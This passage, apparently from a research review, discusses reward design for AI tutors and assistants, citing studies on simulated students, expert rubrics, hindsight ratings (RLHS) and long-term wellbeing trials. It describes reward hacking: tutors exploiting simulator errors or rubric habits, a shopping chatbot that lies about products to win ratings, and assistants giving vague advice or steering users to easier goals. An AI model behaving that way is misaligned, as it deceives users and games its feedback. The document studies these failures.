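The extra reward for Socratic teaching prevents this. It multiplies the basic reward by e^(−2(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the explanation is Socratic. An explanation that is certainly not Socratic keeps only 14% of its reward, so questions earn more than answers. This may be good teaching, but that result comes from the designers' preference, not from evidence from students.

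Multiplying the rewards creates another loophole. If guidance leads the student to a worse move, the basic reward is negative, and multiplying it by a number below 1 brings it closer to zero. With a basic reward of −0.8, a Socratic explanation stays at −0.8, while one in the wrong style rises to −0.11. Explanations that misdescribe the board get the same benefit, so among explanations that make the student play worse, the inaccurate ones score higher. Subtracting a penalty instead would fix this.

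These are cases of the problem in the older sequencing studies, where researchers chose policies using a single model of the student and overestimated the gains. Adak and colleagues report that teachers find simulated students unrealistically attentive, and that comparisons show they make different errors from real learners and learn differently. A developer can check a simulator by giving real and simulated students the same hints. It's important to repeat the check after training, using the kinds of hint the tutor now gives most often, because any simulator error that the training exploited will be in the responses to those hints.

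More realistic data helps, but researchers still have to decide what to measure. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) used 100,000 hours of real one-to-one tutoring to train both a simulated student and a tutor. In conversations with the simulated student, the tutor doubled the student's talking time and increased the number of dialogue turns by 50%. Those may be signs of better teaching, but a tutor could also achieve them by asking unnecessary questions. In StudentBench, the number of messages was only weakly related to learning.

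### Expert judgements of teaching

Experts can judge an explanation in minutes, and they notice faults that a reward based on the student's next answer misses. In the chess study, experts reported seriously misleading errors in 21 of their 74 assessments of the tutor trained with GPT-5.4. That tutor's reward didn't penalise a false explanation if the simulated student still found a good move.

Researchers write rubrics to make expert judgements more consistent. A typical rubric covers whether the tutor noticed the student's mistake, found where it occurred, offered useful guidance and gave the student something to do next. Developers can train a tutor on the resulting scores or on experts' choices between two replies. Because experts are expensive, a language model often judges the replies instead, but Adak and colleagues report that the models' ratings don't match human ratings on every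 part of a rubric.

A tutor can exploit a rubric by showing the habits it rewards, for example by asking a question in every message when a student only needs a short explanation. StudentBench gives reason to worry about this, because its AI tutors followed more of the teaching rules than human tutors did but didn't produce clearly better results. Rubrics are probably safer for ruling out bad replies, such as false statements about the board, than for ranking good ones.

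Researchers rely heavily on such judgements. Adak and colleagues examined about 88 studies of chatbot tutors, most of them published between 2022 and August 2026:

| What the study included | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| An evaluation of teaching quality | 77 |
| A later outcome for the learner or the task | 34 |
| An explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge or state | 20 |
| Help that depended on that estimate | 14 |
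| An estimate, help that depended on it, a teaching policy and a later outcome | 9 |
| A direct measure of human learning | 10 |
| A test of transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

Only nine studies, about one in ten, connected adaptation to any later outcome. The criteria for counting them were loose, since the outcome could be success on a task and didn't have to influence what the tutor did next. Many of the other studies had narrower aims, such as building a better simulated student, so not measuring learning wasn't a failure. But of the 34 studies that reported a later outcome, only ten measured what people had learned. Developers therefore have very little evidence to help them choose a reward that predicts lasting learning.

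### Ratings with hindsight

The developer of an assistant can at least ask users for their ratings after they have found out what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's price and features, while the shopper had to ask. A shopper might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it.

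A shopping chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation can earn a higher rating by falsely claiming that a product meets the shopper's needs. The shopper leaves happy and discovers the truth later. Liang and colleagues' method simulates the purchase and its result before asking for the rating, so the false claim lowers the chatbot's rating.

A user's own prediction of the result depends partly on what the chatbot has said, so the chatbot can raise the rating by raising the user's hopes. The program that simulates the result can't be influenced this way, because its input includes only the product and not the conversation.

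A larger language model played the shoppers and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the chatbot on 200 people and scored each decision by its value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8.

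| Chatbot trained on | Rating after the conversation | Rating after the result | Value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Users rated the two chatbots almost identically after the conversation. A company that compared them by these ratings, as is usual, would have had no reason to prefer the second, even though the first left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

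Real shoppers may be harder to fool than the simulated ones whose ratings trained the first chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such lies. The result was also unusually easy to check, since it depended on whether a television had 8K resolution. The café owner's business plan is harder to judge, because the business might take two years to fail, and it could then be unclear whether the plan, the location or the coffee was the cause.

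Hindsight feedback can be exploited too. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not find out if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have met it too. A chatbot trained on this kind of feedback might become too cautious or steer people towards expensive products. It could also learn to recommend anything that the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well.

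#### Accuracy checks

Liang and colleagues also gave the chatbots three public sets of tests that neither had trained on, covering problems such as false statements, sycophancy and leaks of private information. On one set, TrustLLM, the original model averaged 0.44 for avoiding false statements. Training on immediate ratings left this almost unchanged at 0.43, while training with hindsight raised it to 0.50. Training with hindsight improved the sycophancy score much less, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better), and training on immediate ratings worsened it slightly to 0.700.

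The improvement is better evidence than another shopping score would be, because the chatbot had no chance to learn those tests. If a company repeatedly chose between models by their TrustLLM scores, those scores would gradually become weaker evidence. Accuracy is also only part of what a user needs, since a travel plan can have every fact right and still lead to a bad holiday.

### Asking real users again

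Real users can also report back after acting on the advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. The second request appears when the person opens a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel.

Eight people used it for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 of 182 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that the employer had repealed it.

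Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). This was the only significant change among the five qualities tested, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. Most of the conversations were about homework, and no comparison group rated conversations twice without a related event in between. The surveys may also have changed people's opinions, since one participant said the repeated questions had made the chatbot's flattery more noticeable.

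Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't use the ratings to train anything. If a company trained an assistant on them, the assistant could earn good ratings by giving advice too vague to be proved wrong, and people who had stopped using it might not reply.

People also tend to recover from problems without help, so a user who rates an assistant by how much their life has improved may give it far too much credit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a single session with a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about their breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group. The chatbot probably helped, by about 0.26 SD, but roughly three-quarters of the improvement would have happened anyway.

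### Measuring and training for long-term benefit

Random assignment solves that problem, and some researchers now use it to judge assistants by how they affect people's lives outside the conversation. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app that encourages people to do things such as thanking a friend. People given the app reported more positive emotions than the control group, by 0.23 SD after four weeks and 0.33 SD after six.

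Other results are less favourable to the assistant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided it. The relationship-seeking chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more during conversations, but this benefit faded with repeated use, and the chatbots didn't improve people's psychological and social health. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers used a browser extension to block 36 AI services for people who had agreed to give them up. They recruited from people willing to stop for $40 a week, which excluded those who value AI most, so the benefits in the title may not apply to everyone.

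Trials like these measure the effect of a whole product over weeks. A company can learn from them that something is wrong, but not which replies to change, so they are better suited to checking an assistant than to training it.

Few methods put a real delayed outcome into the reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes one for forecasting, in which an agent estimates the probability of a future event and the system stores the estimate, then gives the reward once the outcome is known. This works because each forecast has its own clear result and usually doesn't affect what happens. Advice is different because the user may follow all, some or none of it, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

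Most preference data still records short-term reactions, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training should also account for slower effects on people's skills, relationships, mood and independence. *Position* (2026) is more specific and asks companies to offer at least one optional mode that rewards results such as less regret and steady progress towards a user's goals. Users would choose the mode and could overrule it, which partly answers the worry that a company would decide what is good for them. But an assistant rewarded for progress could raise its score by persuading people to choose easier goals.
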